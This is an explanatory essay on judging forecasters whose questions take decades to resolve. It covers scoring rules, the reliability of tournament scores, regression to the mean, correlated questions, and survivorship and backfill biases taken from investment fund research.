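# Judging forecasters on questions that take decades to resolve

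## What a forecasting record is meant to show

Forecasters often state their predictions as probabilities, such as a 30% chance of a recession next year or a 5% chance of war between two named countries by 2030. A question *resolves* when people learn the outcome, and anyone can then compare the stated probability with what happened. A person's *track record* is the set of dated, checkable forecasts they have made, with the outcomes where known. Psychologists have collected such records since the 1980s, mostly on questions with a short *horizon*, the time between making a forecast and the date by which its question must resolve. Some of the people with the best records now also forecast events many decades away, and readers deciding whether to believe them have little evidence beyond their short-range scores.

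Suppose an official asks two people how likely it is that humanity will be extinct by 2100. One has studied pandemics and advanced AI for ten years, has never entered a forecasting contest, and answers 6%. The other has no special knowledge of either subject but has several years of excellent scores on questions about elections, oil prices and ceasefires that resolved within twelve months, and answers 1%. The people are invented, but *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) reports these figures as the answers of experts and proven generalist forecasters in a tournament that Karger helped to run. In a follow-up project on AI risk alone, with participants chosen because they disagreed, one side's answer was 25% and the other's was 0.1%.

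When people disagree about a forecast, it is natural to side with the person who has a forecasting record. How sensible that is depends first on what the scores measure.

### Scoring a probability

The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Say 80% and see the event happen, and the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event does not happen the score is 0.64. Lower is better, and a person who says 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. (Much of the literature doubles these figures, so that the scale runs from 0 to 2. Every Brier score here is on the scale from 0 to 1.)

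The *log score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The 80% forecast scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. The two scores differ mainly in how they treat confident errors. If the event does not happen, forecasting 99% instead of 80% raises the Brier score from 0.64 to 0.98, but it nearly triples the log score, from 1.61 to 4.61. Someone who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, and their average stays infinite however well they forecast afterward. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), which uses the opposite sign, compares finishing on minus infinity to losing one's skin.

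Both rules reward honesty. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a Brier score of 0.21 by saying 70% and a worse score of 0.30 by saying 100%. A plain hit rate, the share of questions on which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%, doesn't reward honesty in this way, because it counts 51% and 99% the same. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept the hit rate as a sanity check but never as the main measure.

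### Calibration and discrimination

A good score depends on both *calibration* and *discrimination*. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Suppose three forecasters answer the same ten questions, five of which turn out "yes". Ann gives all ten a probability of 50%. Ben gives 80% to five questions, four of which turn out "yes", and 20% to the other five, one of which turns out "yes". Carl sorts the questions as Ben does but gives them 99% and 1%.

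| | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | perfect | none | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Ben | perfect | good | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Carl | poor | same as Ben's | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The Brier score splits into these parts. The starting point is 0.25, the score for knowing only that half the events happen. Ben's sorting takes off 0.09, the squared distance between his 80% (or 20%) and the overall 50%. Carl's sorting also takes off 0.09, but his overclaiming adds 0.036, the squared gap between 99% and 80%. Carl therefore beats Ann, who knows only the overall rate, by the Brier score but loses to her badly by the log score. Neither ranking is a mistake, because the two rules penalize overconfidence differently, but a reader who sees only one ranking will not notice the difference.

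Calibration alone can mislead. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and one question per cardinal. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but does nothing to distinguish between them. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one of the five front-runners wins, a rate of 20% rather than the forecast 10%. The Brier score, where lower is better, still favours the informed forecaster, but only slightly, at 0.0085 to 0.0099. The log score, where lower is also better, shows a wider gap, 0.032 to 0.056.

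### Allowing for hard questions

Someone who knows only the base rate *b* of a kind of event, and forecasts it every time, will average a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*). That is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen one time in twenty. A forecaster who sticks to one-in-twenty events will therefore look about five times better than one who forecasts toss-ups, without being any more skilled.

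Mixing toss-ups with rare events does not solve this problem. Paleka and colleagues consider 50 toss-ups and 50 events that each have a one-in-twenty chance of happening. One forecaster predicts perfectly which rare events will happen but has no insight into the toss-ups, and gets an average Brier score of about 0.125. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but improves on the toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15, and gets a better average of about 0.1. The average therefore rewards modest insight into toss-ups over perfect foresight of rare events. This matters for the official's question because, if either answer is roughly right, extinction is a rare event, and an ordinary Brier average is least useful for identifying good forecasters of such events.

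Tournament organisers deal with part of the problem by comparing people on the same questions, most simply by subtracting the crowd's score from the forecaster's. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) does this with the median of the eleven preceding forecasts by different people. Lower scores are better, so a score of 0.20 where that median earned 0.30 counts for more than a score of 0.05 where the median earned 0.03. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, describe two refinements. The first divides the difference between the forecaster's score and the average score on each question by the spread of scores on that question, then averages the results over all questions. The second borrows item response theory from school testing, where a statistical model estimates each pupil's ability and how informative each exam question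 is at the same time. This is useful because some forecasting questions are too easy to distinguish between good forecasters.

The public forecasting site Metaculus uses a logarithmic version. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the site's peer score as 100 times the difference between the log of a forecaster's probability and the log of the geometric mean of everyone else's. A forecaster who gives 60% to something that happens, when the others' mean was 40%, gains about 41 points. For ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasting systems, the organisers instead estimated each question's difficulty from all the systems' results, subtracted it from the score, and added back the average difficulty.

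All these adjustments make the score relative. A score of forty-one means the forecaster did forty-one points better than the others who answered, and the same forecast would score lower against better forecasters.

### Better than others, or right?

Calling a forecaster "credible" can mean that they forecast better than other people, or that a listener should adopt their forecast. Atanasov and Himmelstein define forecasting skill as "the tendency to display consistently strong relative performance", which covers only the first meaning. A forecaster can be the best in a group without their forecasts being worth adopting, because someone ranks first even in a group where nobody can forecast as far ahead as the question requires.

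A listener who is fairly sure whom to trust may still end up with a different probability from that person's. Suppose the official thinks there is an 80% chance that the forecaster with the record has the right probability and a 20% chance that the expert does. Weighting their estimates of 1% and 6% accordingly gives 2%, twice the forecaster's figure. With the more extreme pair, 0.1% and 25%, the same weights give 5.1%, about fifty times the forecaster's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the expert's estimate. If she keeps those weights but averages the log odds instead of the probabilities, she gets 0.3%. A track record can help her set the weights, but it does not determine how she should combine the estimates, and here the choice of method changes the answer by a factor of sixteen.

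Both numbers could also be far off. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's figures might be too high or too low, so the better-scored group's 1% should not be read as a measurement.

### Four premises

The official who sides with the good scorer reasons that because this person did well on one-year questions, their view of 2100 deserves more weight than other people's. The argument needs four premises.

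1. The good scores came from skill, not luck.
2. The records we can see are a fair sample of those there were.
3. The questions scored so far are a fair sample of those asked.
4. Skill on near questions carries over to distant ones in the field at issue.

The most familiar worry about a forecasting record is that it reflects luck. *Who has the best probabilities?* estimates that if two people's probabilities typically differ by about 0.1, their average Brier scores over 100 questions must differ by more than 0.02 before equal ability starts to look implausible. But skill does seem to persist. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the top scorers in one large tournament did not fall back towards the average the following year.

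The premise about visible records is easier to overlook, because missing records are hard to notice. Forecasters who do badly can stop publishing, and many professionals never let themselves be scored. Tetlock and colleagues recall that in the earliest large study of expert predictions, Tetlock had to promise wary professionals anonymity before they would cooperate.

A forecaster may also have answered many questions of which only some have resolved, and those that resolve early are not a representative sample. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so anyone scoring forecasts in 2025 could include this question only if the answer was "no". Questions about whether something will happen before a distant date are biased toward "yes" when they resolve early. For example, a question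 about civil war in Sudan before 2036 can resolve early only if the war breaks out. Scoring only the questions that have resolved so far therefore favors some forecasting habits over others, regardless of how forecasters would score once every question had resolved.

The last premise concerns whether skill *transfers* from one subject or time horizon to another, and the available records are weak evidence of either. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions in which 3,353 concern security and defence, nearly all of them from a single database of armed conflicts. Of the 914 from the betting site Polymarket, 468 were about sport. Forecasting these well is a real achievement, but the subjects are some way from AI in 2060. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because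 the questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve, while those that can be checked quickly have a debatable bearing on them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that nobody can evaluate a record of predicting AGI's arrival, because it has not arrived.

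The consequences depend on which premise fails. If luck or vanished records explain the good scores, the official has no reason to prefer her forecaster even on next year's election. If skill doesn't transfer to long-range questions, the forecaster may be very good on next year's election and no better than anyone else on 2100. If all four premises hold, she has a reason to rank one person above another, but she still has to work out how far to trust the probabilities themselves.

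### Three studies

Most of the evidence on these premises comes from three projects, all of which involved Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania.

The earliest of these studies is the one behind Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Beginning in the 1980s, Tetlock gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on topics such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war between states. Some forecasts covered periods of up to 25 years. The study examined how well experts ordinarily forecast, and it had no public winners or losers and no prizes.

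The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's team, was one of five research programmes that competed from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community. The programmes competed to produce the most accurate probabilities, officially measured by the Brier score, on questions that the intelligence community chose. The first two years had more than 200 questions, on subjects such as the price of Brent crude, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. The project recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without training. Each season lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions. After each one, the project moved the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called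 them *superforecasters*. People now also use the word for top scorers in other tournaments, but it originally referred to people who ranked in the top 2% on questions that resolved within months.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought superforecasters together with specialists and asked both groups about the rest of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The tournament's report lists 80 experts (32 on AI, 15 generalists in long-run risk, 12 each on biological and nuclear risk, and 9 on climate), which leaves 89 superforecasters, though some of the organisers' shorter accounts swap the two totals. Participants answered 172 questions with short, medium and long horizons. The gravest were about the probability, by various dates up to 2100, of human extinction and of a catastrophe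 killing at least a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups then had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other. The organisers also wanted to find out whether participants who were accurate on the short-horizon questions tended to hold any particular view on the long-horizon ones, as the Forecasting Research Institute explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

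## Telling skill from luck

The official's argument assumes that good scores come from skill, which some people reject outright. They think world politics is so unpredictable that a good record only shows that someone's preconceptions happened to match events. Mellers, Stone and colleagues point out in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) that if these sceptics are right, a person's accuracy on one set of questions should have little or nothing to do with their accuracy on another.

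Researchers can check for skill by scoring the same people on two separate sets of questions. The *reliability* of a score is the correlation between the two sets of scores. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same relative score and 0 if the two sets of scores are unrelated. If each score is the sum of skill, which carries over from one set to the other, and luck, which doesn't, reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in skill. A reliability of 0.4 then means that skill accounts for 40% of the variance and luck for 60%.

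### How well scores repeat

Most of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project and the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which IARPA ran in 2018 and 2019 to find ways of combining human and machine forecasts.

| Contest | Scores compared | Forecasters | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment, probability forecasts | random halves of each person's questions | 515 | 0.75 |
| Good Judgment, probability forecasts | ranks in seasons 2 and 3 | 412 | 0.37 |
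| Good Judgment, probability forecasts | ranks in seasons 3 and 4 | 244 | 0.44 |
| Good Judgment, prediction markets | earnings ranks in seasons 2 and 3 | 237 | 0.25 |
| Good Judgment, prediction markets | earnings ranks in seasons 3 and 4 | 508 | 0.18 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, season 1 | first 94 and last 94 questions to resolve | 326 | 0.36 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, season 2 | first and second half of the questions to resolve | 547 | 0.54 |

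All of these estimates are further above zero than chance would explain, so the sceptics' strongest claim is wrong. But a reliability of 0.75 would justify much more trust than one of 0.18, and the gap comes mostly from how the researchers made the comparison.

The 0.75 comes from *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), a study of volunteers working alone. The volunteers answered an average of 113 questions each, from a pool of 481 spread over four seasons. The researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves, scored both halves with an adjustment for difficulty, and correlated the scores across people. They did this for 50 random splits and took the median correlation.

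The season-to-season figures come from *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), which ranked people against others in the same experimental group in one season and again in the next. It left out the top 2%, whom the project had promoted to elite teams. Some volunteers traded in prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and were ranked by their earnings. Earnings are less consistent from season to season than Brier scores, probably because one large bet can decide a trader's result for the season, whereas the Brier score on a single question can't be worse than 1.

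Earnings are still some evidence of skill. People who joined the elite teams after reaching the top 2% in the markets forecast about as well on those teams as newcomers who had qualified by their Brier scores.

In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the number of questions each person answered probably mattered most for the reliability of scores. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), volunteers in the first season answered only 14 questions each on average. In the second season, the organisers paid workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who answered about 55 each. In their review, Atanasov and Himmelstein give the resulting reliability as 0.54 and note that scores become more reliable with more questions. Short records can mislead a reader who takes them at face value. In the first season, until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of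 forecasts a volunteer had made predicted later accuracy better than the volunteer's past scores did.

If two sets of unrelated questions give a reliability of *r*, sets twice as long give 2*r*/(1 + *r*), because luck averages out over more questions and skill does not. The 0.75 applies to half of each person's record, so the whole record should have a reliability of about 0.86. Mellers and colleagues found a similar reliability, 0.88, for 743 Good Judgment forecasters who answered an average of 121 questions each. They used Cronbach's alpha, which estimates the reliability of a whole set of questions from how consistently people score across the individual ones.

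### Why random halves look better than seasons

The number of questions may explain some of the difference between 0.75 and roughly 0.4, but probably not all of it. Forecasters had to answer at least 25 questions a season to get paid. If the number of questions were the only difference, the formula implies that two seasons of 25 questions each would correlate at about 0.57. Leaving out the top 2% would matter even less, lowering a correlation of 0.75 only to about 0.73 if scores follow a bell curve.

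Time probably explains more. Two random halves of someone's questions cover the same months, when the person has the same job, free time and interest in the contest. A year later any of these may have changed. A random split also puts related questions in both halves. In November 2011, for example, the tournament asked whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January. Someone who believed, for no good reason, that the Syrian government was secure would have done well on this question and on any similar one in the other half. The same luck would have counted twice and looked like skill.

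The season-to-season figures are therefore a better guide to how a forecaster will do on future questions. But even these cover a gap of only one season, so they don't show whether people who do well at short range also do well at long range. Tetlock's earlier study of experts examined that question directly.

*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019) gives a higher correlation, 0.65, between one year's performance and the next across all the project's forecasters. One likely reason for the difference is that this group mixes people who had training or teammates with people who had neither. Mellers and colleagues found that both training and teamwork went with better scores. Someone who has good teammates two years in a row will look consistently skilled partly because of the team. Ranking people only against others in the same experimental group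 removes this effect.

Consistent scores can also reflect consistent effort. The number of forecasts people made per question had a reliability of 0.98 in *Small steps to accuracy*. People who updated often were no better than others on their first forecast for a question, but much better on their last. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that scores on last forecasts had a reliability of 0.83, against 0.68 for first forecasts. Someone who checks the news every morning and adjusts their forecasts will reliably get good scores on questions that resolve in three months. That habit does little for a forecast about 2100 made today, because the useful news has not happened yet. The reliability of first forecasts is more relevant to the official, and it is still high.

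### Did superforecasters stay super?

Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If scores were pure luck, only about 2% of them would have stayed in the top 2%.

70% is too high for skill alone to explain easily. If yearly scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.65, only about 27% of one year's top 2% should be in the top 2% again the following year. The obvious explanation is that the project put superforecasters, who were already good, in elite teams with some of the best colleagues in the contest. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that, once in these teams, they defied "expectations of regression toward the mean" two years in a row.

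This is good evidence that the project's method worked, but weaker evidence about how well a top scorer will do alone, which is what the official needs to know when listening to one person.

### How much to discount a good score

*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of people picked for extreme scores to score closer to average next time. The less reliable the scores are, the larger the effect.

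Put scores on a scale where the average forecaster gets 0, the standard deviation is 1 and higher is better. Each score *X* is the sum of skill *S* and luck *L*, which are unrelated to each other. The variance of *X* is 1, the variance of *S* is the reliability *r*, and the variance of *L* is 1 − *r*. The best straight-line estimate of *S* multiplies *X* by the covariance of *S* and *X*, divided by the variance of *X*. Since luck is unrelated to skill, that covariance is just the variance of *S*, which is *r*. So:

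expected skill = reliability × observed score

Someone who scores 2 standard deviations above average, with a reliability of 0.44, therefore has an expected skill of 0.88. Their next score has the same expected value, because new luck averages zero. A score of 2 beats about 98% of forecasters and a score of 0.88 beats about 81%, so the best guess is that someone who scored in the top 2% will score at about the top 19% next time. The skill estimate is very uncertain. If scores follow a bell curve, there is about a two-thirds chance that the person's skill is between 0.4 and 1.4. For a market trader with the same score and a reliability of 0.18, the expected skill is only 0.36.

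Several good seasons are much stronger evidence of skill than one. If the person scores 2 in three separate seasons, and scores in any two seasons correlate at 0.44, their expected skill is 1.4, up from 0.88 after one season. The official's forecaster has several years of excellent scores, so the official should discount them much less than a single good season.

Forecasters regress towards the mean of the group they come from. A superforecaster who has a bad year will probably move back towards the superforecaster average, which is well above the average of everyone who signed up.

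### The best of thousands

The winner of a large contest needs the largest discount. The formula removes the same share of every score, 56% when the reliability is 0.44, so it takes the most from the highest scores. The top score is likely to be higher when more people enter. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten entrants scores about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. With a reliability of 0.44, luck accounts for about 0.9 standard deviations of the smaller contest's winning score and about 2.2 of the larger one's.

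The winner of the larger contest is still the better choice, with an expected skill of 1.7 against 0.7. But it would be a mistake to take the score of 3.9 literally, because the best of 10,000 forecasters would score about 3.9 even if none of them had any skill. That score would look very unlikely to anyone who calculated the odds for the winner alone.

If a leaderboard mixes long and short records, people who have answered few questions will be overrepresented at the top and bottom, because scores on short records vary more. The Good Judgment correlation of 0.75 between halves of about 57 questions implies a reliability of roughly 0.35 for a record of 10 questions and 0.84 for a record of 100. To get stable estimates of ability, Mellers and colleagues only included forecasters who had made at least 30 predictions.

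With that precaution, even a fairly short record separates good forecasters from bad ones. Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed, when people had attempted about 15 on average. They then followed both groups over the remaining questions, for most of two years. The gap between the groups averaged 0.54 standard deviations of the scores on a single question. That is large compared with the spread of forecasters' averages over the whole tournament, which had a standard deviation of only 0.29. Luck makes it hard to identify the very best forecaster, so that takes much more evidence than telling good forecasters from bad ones.

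### Twenty questions that count as three

The calculations so far treat each question as a separate test, but the outcomes are often linked. Suppose a forecaster answers 20 questions about which governments will default, need a bailout or lose their credit rating in a currency crisis. If the crisis turns out worse than expected, most of the outcomes will change together.

The average of *n* unrelated scores, each with variance *v*, has variance *v*/*n*. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is instead *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. That is the variance one would get from a smaller number of unrelated questions, called the effective number:

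effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.3, this is 20/6.7, or about 3. (The correlation that matters is between the scores. For someone who gives every question the same probability, other than 50%, Brier scores correlate exactly as the outcomes do.)

Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps. If questions about a currency crisis have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, they can never count for more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent questions, even if there are 200 of them. Five questions on unrelated subjects would be a better test.

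The size of the discount depends heavily on how many unrelated questions a forecaster has answered. If the Good Judgment figures are a fair guide, 20 unrelated questions give a reliability of about 0.5, so a score 2 standard deviations above average implies an expected skill about 1 standard deviation above average. With three unrelated questions, reliability is about 0.14 and the same score implies about 0.3. Someone with 20 good forecasts about one crisis is much closer to the second case.

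Forecasters' profiles don't usually list ρ, but a reader can get a rough idea of it by asking how many separate things would have had to go differently for every forecast in the batch to be wrong. For questions about AI benchmarks, the answer may be one, since a surprise in the general speed of progress could affect all of them.

### One spectacular hit

The hardest record to judge is that of someone famous for a single prediction, such as a commentator who forecast a financial crash when almost nobody else did. It seems perverse to give such a person no credit for being right about something important.

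Suppose crashes happen in one year out of ten, and a commentator gives a 90% chance of a crash every year. Over ten years with one crash, the commentator's Brier score is 0.73, where lower is better. Someone who says 50% every year scores 0.25, and someone who says 10% scores 0.09. Yet the commentator will have called the crash. If 100 of 1,000 commentators forecast this way, and 30 others gave a high probability that year because they saw real warning signs, then 77% of the people who called the crash are habitual alarmists. Picking an adviser at random from everyone who called the crash would usually mean picking one of the worst forecasters.

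In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued that an accurate prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment, because the people most likely to make such a prediction are those who give too little weight to how rare extreme events are.

A single hit is evidence of skill if the commentator isn't a habitual alarmist and has said 90% only once, in public and with a date, when everyone else was saying 10%. The event was nine times as likely if the commentator's probability was right as it was if the crowd's was. But most lone dissenters are wrong. If only one in a hundred has real insight, a single hit raises the chance that this one does from 1% to about 8%. A second hit of the same kind raises it to 45%, and a third to 88%.

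The later hits count this much only if they are unrelated to the earlier ones and the record is complete. Someone who correctly predicts a housing crash, then bank failures and unemployment, has mostly been right about one thing. By the same arithmetic, a 90% call that fails divides the odds by nine, so one failure exactly cancels one hit. A listener who knows about the crash but not the commentator's other 90% calls can't tell whether the chance of skill is 8%, 1%, or much less.

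## Survivorship bias: records that disappear

A listener who has heard of one commentator's famous correct prediction may also never have heard of the commentators who were wrong and left public life. Suppose 1,024 people each publicly call a coin toss once a year and leave public life the first time they are wrong. About 512 remain after one year, 256 after two and 32 after five. Those 32 have perfect five-year records, and each has a 50% chance of being right the next year.

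*Survivorship bias* is the error that comes from studying only the visible records when a record's visibility depends on its results. A survey of the 32 survivors would find 160 calls, all of them right, but the whole group made 1,984 calls and got 992 right. If everyone had stated 90% confidence in every call, the average Brier score would be 0.01 for the survivors and 0.41 for the whole group, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

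The departures distort the surviving records only because they depend on results. If half the callers had left each year for unrelated reasons, such as a new job, about 32 would remain after five years, but only half of their calls would have been right.

Missing records inflate the average and distort *persistence*, the tendency of people who did well in one period to do well in the next. Persistence is the main evidence that forecasting scores reflect skill. Investment funds are the best place to measure both effects because they report returns regularly, bad ones often close, and researchers have recovered most of the closed funds' results.

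### Inflated averages

In *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) took US mutual funds that existed at the end of 1976 and followed them until 1993, whether or not they survived. When a fund merged into another, they calculated its return from the merger terms. They measured performance by *alpha*, the part of a fund's return that market risk and investment style do not explain. Looking only at surviving funds overstated alpha by 0.71 to 0.91 percentage points a year. At 0.8 points a year, the error compounds to about 14% over 17 years.

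Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, collected the returns of all known diversified US equity funds from 1962 to 1995. Of the 2,071 funds, 725 had disappeared by the end. About 3.6% disappeared each year, mostly through mergers. The funds that disappeared had returned about 4 percentage points a year less than the survivors, and those that liquidated had done worse than those that merged.

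Carhart and colleagues then simulated having data only on surviving funds. For every possible run of years within the period, they compared the average return of funds that survived to the end of the run with the average return of all funds. Returns are relative to funds with the same investment objective, and the differences are subject to rounding.

| Length of sample | Survivors only, per year | All funds, per year | Bias |
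|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.31% | 0.24% | 0.07 points |
| 5 years | 0.59% | 0.21% | 0.37 points |
| 10 years | 0.78% | 0.12% | 0.66 points |
| 20 years | 1.02% | 0.08% | 0.94 points |
| 34 years | 1.30% | 0.24% | 1.06 points |

The bias grows with sample length because a fund rarely closes after one bad year. If funds closed because of a single year's return, the bias would be the same at every length. Carhart and colleagues found that returns in each of the previous five years helped to predict whether a fund would last another five. A fund that had a terrible year just before the sample ended is usually still in it, while one that had a terrible year a decade earlier has had time to close. Older years are therefore missing more of the funds that did badly in them, and longer samples contain more of these older years. The bias eventually levels off because, after several years, a bad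 result no longer affects whether a fund survives.

Survivorship bias complicates the usual preference for long records. A longer record is still better evidence about one person, but judging a whole profession by the records of the people still in it gives a more flattering picture the further back those records go.

### Why survivors can look too consistent, or not consistent enough

Suppose 100 funds match the market every year and another 100 gamble, gaining or losing 10 points relative to the market each year with equal probability. None of them has any skill. Any fund that loses 10 points in a year closes at once. After two years, the 100 steady funds remain, along with the 25 gamblers that gained 10 points both times. A researcher who sees only the survivors will find that every fund that beat the market in the first year beat it again in the second. In the full records, 50 gamblers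 beat the market in the first year and half of them lost to it in the second.

Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, showed that this effect could be strong enough to explain the then-new evidence that past fund performance predicts future performance. Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997), in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, reran the 1992 simulation 5,000 times. Each run started with 600 imaginary funds of equal skill but different volatility and removed the worst 10% each year for four years. When they split the 393 survivors into two groups by performance, the better group in one year tended to be the better group in the next.

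Hendricks and colleagues also found a way to recognise the illusion. If survivors are split into eight groups instead of two, the illusion should make the worst group in one year beat the group just above it in the next. A fund that survived a very bad year was probably volatile, and volatile funds that survive have high average returns. A graph of next year's performance against this year's rank would therefore be J-shaped. The later performance of real funds instead rose almost steadily from the worst group to the best, as it would if some funds really were better than others.

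Now suppose that 100 funds all gamble as described above, but a fund closes only if it loses two years running. After two years, 25 funds have won twice, 25 have won and then lost, 25 have lost and then won, and 25 have closed. Among the survivors, half of the first-year winners won again, but every first-year loser won in the second year. Past losers now look like the better investment, although the funds still don't differ in skill.

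So the direction of the error depends on which funds the closing rule removes. Closing funds after one bad year leaves volatile funds that are on a winning run, which makes success look repeatable. Closing them after several bad years removes repeat losers, whose records are the clearest evidence that failure repeats. Both effects can occur at once. In simulations, Carpenter and Lynch (*Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects in Measures of Performance Persistence*, 1998) found that the loss of repeat losers usually matters more when closure depends on several years.

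Real funds mostly close after several bad years. Every January, Carhart and colleagues sorted funds into tenths by alpha over the previous three years, then measured alpha over the following year. The best tenth beat the worst by 0.36 percentage points a month when they included all funds, but by 0.18 when they included only those that lasted to the end of 1995, so leaving out the closed funds hid half of the persistence in performance.

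Their results make the argument of Brown and colleagues an unlikely explanation for the persistence in real funds. They don't contradict the argument itself, which is about what would happen if funds with equal skill closed after one bad period. Most of the persistence in real funds was in bad performance. The best tenth of funds had an alpha of about zero the following year, while the worst tenth lost 0.36 points a month.

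### Records that end on bad luck

Adding the closed records back creates another error. Suppose a researcher finds the calls of all 1,024 coin callers and averages their hit rates. The 512 people who missed the first time score 0%, the 256 who missed the second time score 50%, and so on up to the 32 with 100%. The average is 31%, although everyone had a 50% chance on every call. It is too low because a bad start ends a record before better luck can balance it, and the longer records that follow good starts get no extra weight.

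Linnainmaa (2010), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, makes a similar calculation about families that stop having children after their first boy. The population still has as many girls as boys, but the average family's share of girls is 31%. Linnainmaa argues that fund records are skewed in the same way. In data on 2,599 US equity funds that started in 1984 or later, those that closed in their fifth year had an average alpha of −3.2% a year, partly from lack of skill and partly from bad luck that had no time to reverse.

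To separate the two, Linnainmaa fitted a model in which investors learn about each fund's skill from its returns, and the fund's chance of closing depends on what they have learned. The estimated average true alpha was 0.05% a year, compared with −0.71% in the raw data. This gap of 0.76 percentage points is about as large as ordinary survivorship bias but in the opposite direction. Two other ways of adjusting for risk gave gaps of 0.85 and 0.83 points. These estimates depend on the model, and a CFA Institute (2013) digest of the published article reports that Linnainmaa saw no simple and effective solution.

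The investors in those funds did lose the money, so this correction matters only for judging the managers. Likewise, forecasters who gave up after a bad run were probably better than their records suggest. Multiplying a score by its reliability corrects for much of this, as long as the reader does it for bad records as well as good ones and uses a lower reliability for shorter records, since one wrong call is almost no evidence about the 512 people who left after making it.

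### How many people started?

The official choosing between two forecasts of extinction may worry about the forecasters she never heard of. Those missing forecasters should change her starting guess about how common skill is. But if her forecaster's own record is complete, she should not lower that person's score to allow for them, because the record is the same evidence no matter who else has dropped out.

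Suppose 10 of the 1,024 callers can predict the coin correctly 80% of the time. After five years, about 3 of them and 32 of the others have perfect records, so a caller with a perfect record has a 9% chance of being skilled. A reader who sees only the perfect records might conclude that callers are generally good, and assume before looking at anyone's results that half of them have this skill. That reader would then calculate a 91% chance of skill from the same five correct calls.

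A forecaster's profile page doesn't usually show how many people started alongside them. Organisers can supply that number for someone who rose through a tournament, but probably nobody can for a television pundit.

### Records that begin with good luck

A person's own record may also be incomplete. Linnainmaa describes how fund companies put seed money into new funds privately, then opened those with the best histories to the public. When databases included returns from the private period, a practice known as *backfilling*, the funds' past performance looked better than anyone should have expected in the future.

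Suppose a company starts ten funds whose managers have no skill. The funds' returns relative to the market have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points a year, the figure Carhart and colleagues used in their simulations. After three years, the best of the ten will typically have beaten the market by about 4.4 points a year. The company can open that fund to the public, close the other nine and advertise a three-year record in which every return is genuine.

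Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment pools for wealthy people and institutions, have even more freedom. When Liang (2000) wrote *Hedge Funds: The Living and the Dead*, reporting to databases was voluntary. A manager could wait for a run of good years, then start reporting and add those years to the fund's record. Estimates of survivorship bias in hedge funds from that period are roughly 2 to 3 percentage points a year, well above those for mutual funds, and Liang notes that they vary with the database.

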